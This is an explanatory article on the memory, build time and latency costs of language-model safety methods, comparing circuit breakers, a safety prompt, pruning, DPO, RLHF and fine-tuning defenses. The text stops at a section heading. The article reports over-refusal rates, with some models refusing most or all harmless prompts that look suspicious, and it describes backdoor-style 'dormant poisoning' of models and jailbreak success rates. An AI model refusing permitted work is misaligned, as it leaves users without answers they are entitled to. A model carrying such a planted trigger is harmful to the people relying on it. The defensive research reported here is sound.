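# What Safety Methods for Language Models Cost in Memory, Build Time and Response Speed

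## What does a safety method cost, and when is the cost paid?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Its developers train it first on a very large body of writing, then on examples of instructions and good replies. In the second stage, they usually also teach it to refuse some requests, such as a request for help building a weapon. Many published models still answer a fair share of harmful requests, and users keep finding wordings, known as jailbreaks, that get around the training. Developers therefore apply further safety methods after training. They may alter the model itself, add safety instructions to everything a user sends, or run extra checks on requests and answers.

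All of these methods use computing resources, but at different times. Some take minutes or hours of graphics-card time before the first user arrives and nothing afterwards. Others need no preparation but add a little work to every request. Researchers who propose a method usually report how much safer the model became and much less about the computing resources the method uses. Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, surveyed 27 papers on methods that need no training. According to their survey table, eight of the papers gave running times and two gave memory use.

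### One request, from question to answer

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text that each have a number in a fixed vocabulary. An English token averages about three quarters of a word. The model's weights are the numbers that its developers set by training. To produce text, the model passes a numerical representation of the tokens through those weights, layer after layer. Mistral-7B, a small open model from the French company Mistral and the main example below, has about seven billion weights. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights in a further, shorter round of training on a smaller, more specialised set of examples.

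When someone asks a chatbot how to get red wine out of a carpet, the server may first hold the request in a queue until a graphics card is free. It splits the question into a dozen or so tokens and puts any standing instructions from the operator in front of them. In the next step, called prefill, the model processes the whole input, including the standing instructions, in one parallel pass and produces the first token of the answer. The delay up to this point is the time to first token. Suruliraj, in *What is time to first token (TTFT)?*, divides it into queueing, prefill, the first decoding step and network overhead, and notes that prefill is often the largest part when the prompt is long.

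The model generates the remaining tokens one at a time, in a stage called decoding. At each step, it computes one token from all the text so far and appends it, until it produces a token that marks the end. To avoid repeating the work on earlier text at every step, the server stores two lists of numbers for each token at each layer, the keys and the values, which later tokens need. This store is called the KV cache. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, calculates that for a text of *n* tokens, the cache reduces the work in attention, the part of the network that relates tokens to one another, from the order of *n*³ to *n*², and the work in the feed-forward layers from *n*² to *n*. But the cache uses extra memory. For LLaMA 2-13B, a single text of 8,192 tokens needs a 6.7 GB cache on top of the 26 GB of weights.

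*Accelerating Cross-Model LLM Inference via Attention Map Reuse* (2026) restates the usual account that calculation speed limits prefill, while the speed of fetching weights and cached values from memory limits decoding. Extra input and extra output are therefore not interchangeable. The model can process a few hundred more input tokens together, but it needs another pass for each additional output token.

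### Where safety methods intervene

Developers use methods that change the weights before the model receives any requests. A developer fine-tunes the model on examples of good behaviour, or deletes weights that contribute to bad behaviour, and saves the result. If the developer stores the change in the weights themselves, the altered model processes the carpet question in the same steps as the original, with the same number of input tokens.

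Methods that add text to the prompt don't change the model's weights, so they suit developers who can only use a model through an API. An operator can also rewrite the text in minutes. But the added text makes the input longer, so for each request the model has to process the extra tokens during prefill and keep them in the KV cache while it generates the answer.

The remaining methods add checks or computation at run time. A guard model, a separate classifier, may label each request or draft answer as safe or unsafe. Activation steering adds a fixed vector to the model's internal signals during each pass. Contrastive decoding computes every output token twice, once normally and once under a prompt designed to bring out bad behaviour, then lowers the scores of tokens that the second prompt makes more likely.

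Researchers group safety methods in more than one way. *A Comprehensive Evaluation Framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs* (Azmat, Abbas and colleagues, 2025) separates fine-tuning, interventions while the model is answering, and correction of finished answers. In the training-free study, Si and colleagues sort methods by whether they act on the input, the model's internals or the output. Methods that act in the same place can still add computation at different times. The "internal" group includes both activation steering, which adds computation to every pass, and parameter editing, which computes a correction to the weights offline and adds no computation later.

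The same idea can add work either when a model is built or each time it answers. *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks Through Goal Prioritization* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to make models put safety ahead of helpfulness. One is a long prompt that works on an unmodified model. The other is to fine-tune the model on about 10,000 ordinary queries and 500 harmful ones, after which a short instruction is enough. Fine-tuning moves most of the added work from the requests to the build.

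### The two accounts

The building phase is the one-time work of applying a method before the model serves anyone. Its two measures are peak memory, the most graphics-card memory in use at any moment of the job, and build time, the wall-clock time the job takes on stated hardware. A job that takes twice as long is an inconvenience, but a job that needs 36 GB will not run on a 24 GB card unless the developer finds a way to shrink it. Peak memory therefore matters more than average memory. Azmat and colleagues, who measured memory while models were answering, also recorded only the peak, because readings at the start and end of a run can miss the maximum.

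During deployment, when the model answers requests, a safety method can add extra tokens, latency and resident memory, which is the memory the method occupies while the service runs. Latency can be measured as time to first token or as end-to-end latency, the time from the user's input to the complete answer. A safety prompt directly increases time to first token. Its effect on end-to-end latency also depends on the length of the answer, since a refusal is usually short.

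Resident memory varies even more between methods. A guard model keeps a second set of weights in GPU memory, while a long prompt adds only its own entries to the KV cache. When Si and colleagues added Zhang and colleagues' prompt to LLaMA2-7B's input, the average input grew from 86 to 896 tokens, but peak memory during answering rose only from 26.4 to 27.1 GB.

Building a safety method takes the same amount of work however many people use the model, but the work it adds to each request accumulates with traffic. Forty minutes of building is therefore a lot for a model that will answer a hundred questions and very little for one that will answer ten million.

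### The pruning study and its four methods

*Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (Si, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports much of what competing methods require, both to build and to deploy, on the same models. The team, at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, proposes a pruning method of its own, so it has a stake in the result. The researchers tested three instruction-tuned models: Mistral-7B, Mistral-Nemo (12 billion weights) and Mistral-Small (23 billion). They ran all experiments on a node with an 80 GB A100, an Nvidia data-centre card. For the deployment figures, they timed requests from MT-Bench, a standard set of open-ended questions.

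**Circuit breakers.** *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that works on the model's internal signals instead of its wording. When a model writes a harmful answer, its layers show a characteristic pattern of activity. The method fine-tunes the model until its pattern on harmful text is unrelated to the original one, so the answer breaks down partway through.

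The training uses two sets of text. On the harmful set, it minimises the cosine similarity between the old and new patterns, counting negative values as zero, so it stops pushing the patterns apart once they are at right angles. On a "retain" set, made up mostly of harmless conversations, it minimises the distance between the old and new patterns to preserve ordinary behaviour. Over the run, the multiplier on the similarity term falls from a constant α to α/2, while the multiplier on the distance term rises from zero to α/2.

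The fine-tuning uses LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. Zou and colleagues ran 150 steps of 16 examples each, which took 20 minutes on one A100. The pruning study lists the same time (1,200 seconds) for Mistral-7B, but it used a downloaded copy of the finished model and did not repeat the training. Other models may take longer. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) used 500 steps because preliminary experiments showed that its models needed more training.

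The **Goal Prioritization prompt** of Zhang and colleagues is 775 tokens long by the pruning study's count. It opens with instructions to be harmless and helpful, to always put safety first, and to refuse if an answer could be unsafe. Two worked examples follow. In the first, a user asks how to get good grades, and the model's reply begins with a line of "internal thoughts" that identifies the query as safe, then gives ten study tips. In the second, a user asks how to handle a bomb threat and then demands instructions for making a bomb. The internal thoughts identify the conflict with the safety priority, and the final response is a one-sentence refusal. The prompt ends with an instruction to use the same two-part format for the real query.

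More than half of the words in this prompt belong to the advice about grades. The server processes them again with every request, including the one about the carpet, unless it can reuse earlier work. The format also adds output, because the model writes its internal thoughts before each answer. An operator can hide these thoughts from the user, but the model still has to generate them, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this small overhead.

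**Greedy and beam pruning.** Pruning a weight means setting it to zero. Si and colleagues first collect examples of the target model's own behaviour. They send it unsafe prompts and label the answers with Llama Guard 4, a 12-billion-weight classifier from Meta. They then use clustering to pick 32 varied examples each of safe and unsafe behaviour, with answers capped at 50 tokens.

They then run the model on these examples and score each weight by multiplying its absolute size by the strength of the signals reaching it. They count only signals from the answer's tokens, because the harm lies in the answer. Dividing a weight's score on unsafe answers by its score on safe ones gives a high ratio when the weight matters mainly for unsafe answers. The calculation doesn't need gradients, which training uses to adjust weights and which are one reason fine-tuning takes so much memory.

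Each pruning step zeroes the top 10% of weights in one matrix, and the steps repeat until at least 3% of the model's weights are gone. Greedy pruning always picks the matrix with the highest combined score. Beam pruning keeps five partly pruned models, tries up to five continuations of each, and retains the five that best preserve safe answers while getting worse at unsafe ones. It searches further ahead than greedy pruning and takes correspondingly longer. Pruning in repeated steps appears to be essential. When 3% of the weights were removed uniformly in a single pass, Mistral-7B still gave unsafe answers 11.2% of the time, and its score for answer quality fell from 8.07 to 2.70 out of 10.

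### What the methods cost

The study's cost figures are as follows. A dash means that the method has no building phase.

| Model | Method | Peak memory in building (GB) | Build time (s) | Input time per request (ms) | Extra input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Unmodified | – | – | 35.0 | 0 |
| | Circuit breakers | 36 | 1,200 | 34.5 | 0 |
| | Goal Prioritization prompt | – | – | 81.4 | 775 |
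| | Greedy pruning | 18 | 455 | 34.7 | 0 |
| | Beam pruning | 18 | 2,457 | 34.9 | 0 |
| Mistral-Nemo | Unmodified | – | – | 42.8 | 0 |
| | Circuit breakers | 59 | 1,500 | 42.0 | 0 |
| | Goal Prioritization prompt | – | – | 114.4 | 775 |
| | Beam pruning | 29 | 5,758 | 42.5 | 0 |
| Mistral-Small | Unmodified | – | – | 70.4 | 0 |
| | Circuit breakers | 65 | 2,040 | 70.0 | 0 |
| | Goal Prioritization prompt | – | – | 231.5 | 775 |
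| | Beam pruning | 48 | 16,722 | 69.9 | 0 |

Every method that changes the weights adds work when the model is built but leaves input time within a millisecond of the unmodified model's. The prompt more than doubles input time, though it takes no work to build. Pruning does not speed the model up, because a model with 3% of its weights set to zero in scattered positions still does as many multiplications as before unless special software skips them.

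The input times are too short to be the times for complete answers. In the training-free study, Si and colleagues found that LLaMA2-7B, a model of about the same size, took an average of 8.6 seconds to answer an MT-Bench question on a 40 GB A100. Thirty-five milliseconds is plausible for prefill alone, so the column probably approximates time to first token on an idle server. If so, the prompt adds 46 milliseconds before the answer to the carpet question begins, and the table does not include the extra time spent decoding the internal thoughts.

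Memory, build time and response delay grow at different rates as models get larger. From Mistral-7B to Mistral-Small, the number of weights rises a little more than threefold, and the delay that the prompt adds rises roughly in proportion, from 46 to 161 milliseconds. Beam pruning's build time rises almost sevenfold, to more than four and a half hours, while that of circuit breakers less than doubles. Pruning needs half as much memory as circuit breakers on Mistral-7B, but about three quarters as much on Mistral-Small. Si and colleagues present pruning as the option for developers with little hardware, and their figures support this better for the small model than for the large one.

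The 18 GB peak probably doesn't include labelling the examples, because Llama Guard 4 has 12 billion weights, which take up 24 GB at the usual two bytes each. A developer could label the examples elsewhere or use a smaller classifier, but the labelling is still necessary.

### What the costs bought

To measure safety, Si and colleagues sent the models harmful requests from HarmBench, a public collection, and counted an answer as unsafe if Llama Guard 4 flagged it and it contained no stock refusal phrase. To measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, they used prompts from JailbreakBench that are harmless but look suspicious. A separate model graded the quality of MT-Bench answers from 1 to 10. These are the results for Mistral-7B:

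| Method | Unsafe answers (%) | Over-refusal (%) | Answer quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 22.8 | 22.7 | 8.07 |
| Circuit breakers | 0.0 | 100 | 8.16 |
| Goal Prioritization prompt | 0.0 | 59.7 | 7.33 |
| Greedy pruning | 1.67 | 46.0 | 6.96 |
| Beam pruning | 1.17 | 46.0 | 7.13 |

The drop in unsafe answers after pruning is far too large to be chance. The 95% interval is 18.0% to 27.8% for the unmodified model and 0.33% to 2.33% for beam pruning. The exact level is less certain because Llama Guard 4 both selected the examples for pruning and scored the results, which may favour pruning somewhat, and because it caught only 69% of unsafe content in Meta's own tests. Its verdicts matched those of GPT5-mini, a stronger general model, 84% of the time.

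The prompt protected the model better than pruning did under deliberate attack. Four automated jailbreak techniques succeeded against the unmodified Mistral-7B in 46% to 54% of attempts. The prompt cut that to between 0% and 8%, and beam pruning cut it to between 1% and 22%. The prompt therefore gave the strongest protection of the four methods and required no building, but it slows responses and causes refusals.

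The model with circuit breakers refused every harmless prompt that looked suspicious, which makes it of little use for such prompts. It did not refuse everything, since its MT-Bench answers were as good as before. Zou and colleagues had also found that their Mistral-7B's refusals of ordinary requests from real users rose only from 2.0% to 3.4%. The two findings are compatible if the method misfires mainly on requests that resemble harmful ones, though a refusal rate of exactly 100% is still surprising.

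On the larger models, by contrast, circuit breakers took 1,500 and 2,040 seconds to build and produced no measurable improvement in safety. Unsafe answers went from 24.2% to 24.3% on Mistral-Nemo and from 15.8% to 17.2% on Mistral-Small. Beam pruning reduced unsafe answers on the same two models to 4.33% and 3.83%, but raised over-refusal from 17.7% and 16.3% to about 25%. The prompt again eliminated unsafe answers, but raised over-refusal to 41.7% and 61.3%.

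The two accounts record only memory, seconds and tokens. They leave out lost helpfulness, which affects users whose reasonable questions go unanswered. No fixed rate converts lost helpfulness into computing requirements, so any comparison of those requirements has to consider both. Out of a hundred harmless but suspicious-looking requests, Mistral-7B refuses about 37 more with the prompt than it does unmodified, and about 23 more with beam pruning. The difference may hardly matter for a general chatbot that seldom receives such requests, but it could easily outweigh both the 46 milliseconds and the 41 minutes of building for a service that answers questions about medicines or computer security.

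## How much memory does it take to build a safer model?

Mistral-7B has 7.24 billion weights, which take up 14.5 GB at two bytes each. A GPU with slightly more memory than that can run the model. Fine-tuning all the weights in the usual way takes about 116 GB, not counting the memory used to process the training texts. Safety methods differ in how much of this extra memory they need, and some need more on top of it.

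### What a training step keeps in memory

A training step begins with a forward pass, in which the model processes a batch of texts and the training program measures the error in its predictions. In the backward pass, the program works from the last layer to the first and calculates a gradient for every weight, which is the rate at which the error changes as that weight changes. An algorithm called the optimizer then uses the gradients to adjust the weights. At its highest point, the job needs roughly

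peak memory ≈ weights + gradients + optimizer state + activations.

Activations are the intermediate results of the forward pass that the program keeps for the backward pass. The sum is a slight overestimate because the backward pass frees activations as it computes gradients.

Most developers use the Adam optimizer, which keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of the gradient's square, and uses them to set the size of each adjustment. Most also train in mixed precision, doing the bulk of the calculation in 16-bit numbers and storing the optimizer's values in 32-bit ones. *ZeRO* (2019) gives the standard memory count for this combination. Each weight needs 2 bytes for its working copy, 2 for its gradient, and 12 for the optimizer, which stores the two averages and a master copy of the weight at 4 bytes each. The master copy is needed because a 16-bit number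 holds only a few significant digits, so an adjustment of one part in ten thousand would be lost to rounding, even if it were repeated thousands of times.

At 16 bytes per weight, Mistral-7B needs 116 GB, Mistral-Nemo (12.25 billion weights) needs 196 GB and Mistral-Small (22.25 billion) needs 356 GB, so none of them fits on an 80 GB data-centre card.

Other papers count differently. *BAdam* (2024) gives 18 bytes per parameter because it assumes the program converts gradients to 32 bits. *MegaTrain* (2026) gives a minimum of 12, with no master copy. For Mistral-7B, the range is 87 to 130 GB, so the formula's estimate can be off by up to a quarter, even before adding the memory that depends on batch size.

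### Activations and gradient checkpointing

The first three terms depend only on the number of trained weights, but activations also depend on the training texts. *SlideDP* (2026) gives their size as proportional to the product of the number of layers, the width of each layer, the length of the texts and the number of texts in a batch. Doubling either the length of the texts or the number in a batch doubles this term.

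Mistral-7B has 32 layers and represents each token as 4,096 numbers. Storing those numbers at every layer for a batch of 16 texts with 1,024 tokens each takes 4.3 GB. Each layer also produces several other intermediate results, so the total is a multiple of that. These stored results, called activations, can account for nearly all the memory in use when batches are large, according to *A Primer on Matrix Subspace Optimization* (2026).

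Gradient checkpointing reduces activation memory. The program saves only the values passed from one layer to the next and recalculates the rest layer by layer during the backward pass. *An Efficient Heterogeneous Co-Design for Fine-Tuning on a Single GPU* (2026) reports that this saves more than 80% of activation memory but requires 30% more computation. At that rate, the 4.3 GB in the example would be more than 21 GB without checkpointing.

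For a model with *P* weights and a batch of *T* tokens, *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) uses the usual estimate of about 2*PT* operations for a forward pass and 6*PT* for a forward and backward pass together. Checkpointing repeats the forward pass, which raises the total from 6*PT* to 8*PT*, an increase of a third.

Checkpointing slows the growth of activation memory but doesn't stop it. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports peak memory on a single 140 GiB card for batches of 1 to 1,024 texts, each 1,024 tokens long. In full training, peak memory still rose with batch size when checkpointing was used, but less steeply. A developer who runs out of memory can also split the batch. For example, the program can process two texts at a time and add up the gradients over eight rounds before adjusting the weights. The update is then close to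 that of a batch of 16, but the activations take only as much memory as those of a batch of two. Splitting doesn't reduce the memory needed for a single long text.

### LoRA and quantized LoRA

The weights that LoRA freezes need no gradients, master copy or running averages, so each takes 2 bytes instead of 16. For a frozen matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, which holds 16.8 million weights, a LoRA of rank 16 adds one matrix of 4,096 by 16 and one of 16 by 4,096, for a total of 131,072 trainable numbers. Adding such pairs to every attention and feed-forward matrix in Mistral-7B gives about 42 million trainable numbers. These take 0.7 GB at 16 bytes each, so total memory, excluding activations, falls from 116 GB to about 15 GB.

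A measured run agrees well with this estimate. In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, with a LoRA of rank 8 and two texts per batch. Peak memory was 18.68 GB, of which the model's weights took 16.1 GB and everything else took 2.6 GB.

Quantized LoRA, usually called QLoRA, also shrinks the frozen weights by storing them in 4 bits instead of 16. It expands them briefly for each calculation and keeps the added matrices in higher precision. Mistral-7B's weights then take 3.6 GB plus a small amount for scaling factors, and the total before activations is between 4 and 5 GB.

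Both techniques still need activations, the intermediate results from each layer, because the program has to work backwards through the frozen layers to find the gradients of the added matrices in earlier ones. *Efficient Fine-Tuning Methods for Portuguese Question Answering* (2026) reports 15.6 GB for training Sabiá-7B, a Portuguese model, with LoRA on a 4-bit base. The quantized weights can account for only about a quarter of that.

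The same paper reports much larger relative savings for BERTimbau-Base, a small Portuguese model, which needed 14.5 GB for full fine-tuning, 3.7 GB with LoRA and 1.9 GB with QLoRA. A model of this type has roughly 110 million weights. Its weights, gradients and optimizer state take up less than 2 GB, so LoRA cannot have saved 10.8 GB by shrinking them. Some of the saving may come from activations, since LoRA doesn't compute gradients for frozen matrices and so doesn't need to store their inputs for that purpose. Some may also come from settings that differed between the runs.

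### Direct preference optimization and the second model

Ordinary fine-tuning needs one model in memory. Many safety objectives compare the model being trained with a frozen copy of itself, so that it learns the new behaviour without drifting too far from the old.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is the most common of these. It trains on pairs of answers to the same request, one preferred and one rejected. For safety, the preferred answer might be a refusal and the rejected one a set of instructions for a crime. Write *p*(*w*) and *p*(*l*) for the probabilities that the model in training gives to the preferred and rejected answers, and *r*(*w*) and *r*(*l*) for those of the frozen copy, called the reference model. DPO minimises

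−log σ( β [ log *p*(*w*)/*r*(*w*) − log *p*(*l*)/*r*(*l*) ] ),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β sets how strongly the reference restrains the model. The loss falls as the model comes to favour the preferred answer more than the reference did.

The reference model never changes, so it needs only 2 bytes per weight. Full DPO therefore takes about 18 bytes per weight, or 130 GB for Mistral-7B, not counting activations.

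There are several ways to avoid keeping the second model, the reference, in memory. Its probabilities for a fixed set of answers never change, so *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends calculating them all before training starts, saving two numbers per pair to disk, and then removing the reference from the card. For a model of 70 billion weights, this frees about 140 GB. The guide also says this doubles the available memory, which overstates the saving for full fine-tuning, where the reference takes up only 2 of the 18 bytes per weight. The claim is closer to the truth for LoRA with a separate reference, where the two frozen copies take up most of the memory.

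LoRA doesn't need a separate reference model, because the original weights are already in memory and the program can get the reference's probabilities by switching off the added matrices for one pass. Another option is to keep the reference in the computer's ordinary memory. *Attention Sensitivity Is Not Enough* (2026), which trains Llama-2-7B against a frozen copy with a different objective, reports a peak of about 80 GB, including 13 GB for the copy. Running the copy once off the graphics card and saving its outputs would free those 13 GB but lengthen the start-up from 3 minutes to about 15.

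DPO also raises the activation term, because each example contains two answers. *TeleBoost* (2026), a paper on video models, points out that the standard implementation keeps the activations of both answers until the backward pass. This isn't mathematically necessary, because the gradient of the loss is a single number multiplied by the difference between two gradients, one for each answer. A program can calculate the number first and then process the answers one after the other, though this takes some extra computation.

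For full DPO, the most detailed measurements are in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025). The run trained an 8-billion-weight model across eight cards, with weights and gradients in 32 bits. This also takes 16 bytes per weight (4 for the weight, 4 for its gradient and 8 for the optimizer state), or 119.6 GiB. (A GiB is 1.07 GB, and many tools label GiB as GB.) Six of the cards held 16.25 GiB each and the other two held 11.09 GiB each, for a total of 119.7 GiB.

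The calculated total and the reading agree partly by luck. The calculation leaves out the reference model, which would add 29.9 GiB at 32 bits, but the reading was most likely taken just after an update, when the program had already cleared the gradients, which take up the same amount. The program had reserved 196 GiB on the cards, including the space it needed at busier moments. That is about 26 bytes per weight, so a developer who had planned by the formula alone would have been well short of memory.

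At the other end of the range, *Retrieval Improvements Do Not Guarantee Better Answers* (2026) describes a DPO run on Mistral-7B that fitted on one 40 GB card. It used LoRA on 8-bit weights and processed two pairs at a time. The run was meant to improve answers about AI policy, not to make the model safer. In the pruning study, Si and colleagues used DPO with LoRA to make Mistral-7B safer, but unsafe answers fell only from 22.8% to 17.0%. Every other method they tried on that model, except pruning in a single pass, reduced unsafe answers far more.

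### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

DPO trains on answers collected in advance, whereas in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) the model writes new answers during training and learns from their scores. The usual algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), uses four models, according to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025). The policy is the model being trained. A reward model scores its answers, for instance for harmlessness. A frozen reference model again limits the policy's drift. A value model, also called the critic, predicts each answer's score, so that training rewards the policy only for answers that score better than expected.

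The program trains the policy and the critic, which takes 16 bytes per weight each, and only runs the other two models, which takes 2 bytes per weight each. If all four are the same size, the total is 36 bytes per weight of the policy. The models can differ in size, however. According to the survey, OpenAI trained its 175-billion-weight InstructGPT with a 6-billion-weight reward model. The program also generates answers during training, which requires a KV cache.

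Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) removes the critic. The policy writes several answers to each request, and their average score replaces the critic's prediction. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, estimates that dropping the critic frees close to half the memory. By the formula, memory falls from 36 bytes to 20, a saving of 44%. In mathematics and programming, a simple checker can also replace the reward model. Safety training can seldom save that memory too, because judging whether an answer is harmful usually takes another model.

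The table applies these counts to the three Mistral models, assuming that all the models in a job are the same size and that a LoRA of rank 16 is used on all attention and feed-forward matrices. It excludes memory for activations.

| Method | Bytes per weight | Mistral-7B (GB) | Mistral-Nemo (GB) | Mistral-Small (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with four models | 36 | 261 | 441 | 801 |
| GRPO with a reward model | 20 | 145 | 245 | 445 |
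| DPO with a reference model | 18 | 130 | 221 | 401 |
| Full fine-tuning | 16 | 116 | 196 | 356 |
| LoRA | about 2.1 | 15 | 25 | 46 |
| LoRA on 4-bit weights | about 0.6 | 4 | 7 | 13 |

Real reinforcement learning runs are harder to compare with the formula because the programs split the work among several cards or move part of it elsewhere. *Unlocking the Critic* reports a PPO run on eight 80 GB cards that reserved 32.4 GB on each, or 259 GB in total. With a critic that was already trained and kept frozen, the run reserved 23.0 GB per card. The paper attributes 7.0 GB of the difference to the critic's training data structures and 2.4 GB to its activations. At 14 bytes per weight for gradients and optimizer state, 7.0 GB on each of eight cards would correspond to a critic of about four billion weights.

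*The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) reports a GRPO run that peaked at 50 GB of GPU memory and a variant that also kept training the reward model, which peaked at 62 GB. Both ran on four 80 GB GPUs and moved some of the training state to the computer's ordinary memory, so their total memory use was higher than these figures. Training the reward model alongside the policy added 12 GB to the GPU peak, even with some of the training state moved off the GPUs.

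### Circuit breakers

Unlike DPO, which compares probabilities, circuit breakers compare internal activations, so each batch requires the original model's activations as well as the new ones. Because the method uses LoRA, the program can compute the original activations from the same weights with the added matrices switched off, without a second copy of the model. It must store these activations until it has compared them. For 16 texts of 1,024 tokens, the activations from all 32 layers of Mistral-7B take 4.3 GB, as in the earlier example, and the method uses both a harmful and a harmless set of texts. The activations stored for the backward pass take additional memory.

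In the pruning study's cost table, circuit breakers use a peak of 36, 59 and 65 GB of memory on the three Mistral models, or 21.5, 34.5 and 20.5 GB after subtracting the 16-bit weights. Mistral-Small, the largest, uses 14 GB less than Mistral-Nemo by the second measure, although it has more and wider layers and should need more memory for activations under the same recipe. The researchers presumably used smaller batches, shorter texts or checkpointing for Mistral-Small, which would mean the three figures don't come from the same recipe.

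The paper also gives conflicting memory figures for circuit breakers on Mistral-7B, the smallest model. The cost table lists 36 GB, but the main results table lists 18 GB, with 36 GB for DPO instead. The cost table is more believable because its figure matches the range of 36 to 65 GB in the paper's text, and because the results table appears to have another error. Most of the response times it lists for Mistral-7B are those of Mistral-Small.

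### Pruning with forward passes only

A method that never runs a backward pass needs no gradients or optimizer state, and it can discard each layer's activations once the next layer has used them, so its memory should stay close to 2 bytes per weight. *AGZO* (2026) compares ordinary training with methods that use only forward passes, which nudge the weights at random and measure how the error changes. On a model with 0.6 billion weights, ordinary training ran out of memory as the texts grew longer or the batches larger, while the forward-only methods still ran and used much less memory.

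The pruning method of Si and colleagues also uses forward passes only, and its measured peaks test the prediction:

| Model | 16-bit weights (GB) | Measured peak (GB) | Difference (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 14.5 | 18 | 3.5 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 24.5 | 29 | 4.5 |
| Mistral-Small | 44.5 | 48 | 3.5 |

The difference hardly changes as the model triples in size. If the study's figures are really in GiB, the differences are 4.5, 6.2 and 6.6 GiB, which are still small additions.

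The method saves memory in two ways. First, it standardises the scores within each matrix and then needs only one total per matrix to decide where to prune, so it doesn't have to hold every weight's score at once. A 32-bit score for every weight in Mistral-Small would take 89 GB, so the program cannot be holding them all. Second, beam pruning explores five partly pruned models at a time without keeping five copies. It records which weights each version has lost and rebuilds the version when its turn comes, so its memory use peaks at 18 GB on Mistral-7B, the same as greedy pruning.

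Si and colleagues also pruned an 8-bit version of Mistral-7B, whose weights take up 7.2 GB. Pruning reduced the share of unsafe answers from 20.7% to 3.83%. They don't report the peak memory for that run.

These figures support the claim that pruning needs little memory, but they don't show that it needs less than fine-tuning in general. Wang and colleagues' LoRA run used 18.68 GB on a slightly larger model, almost the same as pruning. Much of the gap between 18 GB for pruning and 36 GB for circuit breakers probably comes from the batch size and text length of one recipe, and a developer could narrow it with smaller batches, checkpointing or 4-bit weights. The study didn't test how well circuit breakers would work with those changes.

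### Keeping a model safe during other fine-tuning

A model often refuses fewer harmful requests after developers fine-tune it for an unrelated task, such as sorting news articles. Some defenses work during that fine-tuning. Developers would run the training anyway, so the relevant measure is how much extra memory the defense needs.

Wang and colleagues propose one called PACT. They found that refusals depend heavily on a few dozen tokens, such as "I" and "cannot". PACT lets the model learn its new task freely but penalises it when its probabilities for 50 of these tokens move away from those of a frozen reference. The researchers measured the cost on Llama-3.1-8B, which they trained to classify news with 10% harmful examples mixed in:

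| Method | Peak memory (GB) | Training time (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 18.68 | 1,071 |
| Constrained fine-tuning | 21.86 | 1,590 |
| PACT | 33.95 | 1,711 |

In the paper, PACT takes 1.82 times the memory and 1.60 times the time of ordinary fine-tuning. Compared with constrained fine-tuning, an earlier defense that also holds the model near its starting point, PACT takes only 8% more time but 55% more memory.

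PACT used an extra 15.3 GB of memory. A second 16-bit copy of the model would take 16.1 GB, so the reference model probably accounts for almost all of the increase. If so, most of that extra memory was avoidable. Because the runs used LoRA, the program could have switched off the added matrices to get the reference's probabilities instead of loading a second copy. This would not have shortened training much, because the program would still have needed the extra passes.

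In the same setting, the PACT model gave harmful answers to 1% of HarmBench requests. Adding 500 safe examples to the training data instead, which needs no second model, left the rate at 84.5%.

*Defending Against Dormant Poisoning Attacks Across Language and Multimodal Agents* (Lee, Patil and colleagues, 2026) compares five defenses against a more deliberate threat, in which an attacker publishes a model that behaves safely but has been prepared so that harmless fine-tuning brings out harmful behaviour. The researchers took a version of Qwen2.5-3B, a small Alibaba model, that had been prepared this way and fine-tuned it on school mathematics problems. Without a defense, it then gave harmful answers to 92.5% of HarmBench requests and refused 3.2% of harmless requests.

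| Defense | Peak memory (GB) | Time per step (s) | Harmful answers (%) | Over-refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDelta | 23.7 | 2.73 | 4.0 | 14.8 |
| Safety-mix | 23.7 | 2.98 | 0.5 | 56.0 |
| Lisa | 29.4 | 2.71 | 1.5 | 21.2 |
| Lookahead Defense | 32.6 | 3.16 | 1.0 | 7.6 |
| AsFT | 34.0 | 2.87 | 87.0 | 12.8 |

Lee and colleagues give no memory figure for undefended fine-tuning, but 23.7 GB is a good guess. Safety-mix only adds safe examples to the training data, and SafeDelta corrects the weights after training, so neither should need much extra memory during training. For a model with about 3.1 billion weights, 23.7 GB is less than half of what 16 bytes per weight would give. The runs must therefore have used a setup that needs less memory than the standard one, and the absolute figures would be higher with the standard setup.

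Lisa adds 5.7 GB to that baseline. It alternates between training for safety and training for the task, and keeps the two resulting sets of weights close together. One extra 16-bit set of weights would take 6.2 GB, or 5.7 GiB. Lookahead Defense, the researchers' own method, adds 8.9 GB. Before each update, it tests a trial version of the updated model on a small set of harmful requests and harmless rewrites of them. It penalises the update only if the trial version has become less likely to refuse the harmful requests or more likely to refuse the harmless ones.

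Safety-mix and Lookahead Defense both nearly eliminated harmful answers, so the benefit of the 8.9 GB was a drop in over-refusal from 56% to 7.6%. But using more memory doesn't reliably give a better result. AsFT used the most, and the model still answered 87% of harmful requests. AsFT guides training using the difference between a safe model and the same model before safety training, but in this test the attacker had prepared the model that AsFT treated as safe.

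## How much do several hundred extra prompt tokens slow a reply?

In the pruning study, the 775-token Goal Prioritization prompt added 46 to 161 ms to the input time, depending on the model. A short calculation accounts for most of this delay, and developers can use it to estimate the delay for other prompts, models and cards.

### The operations in prefill

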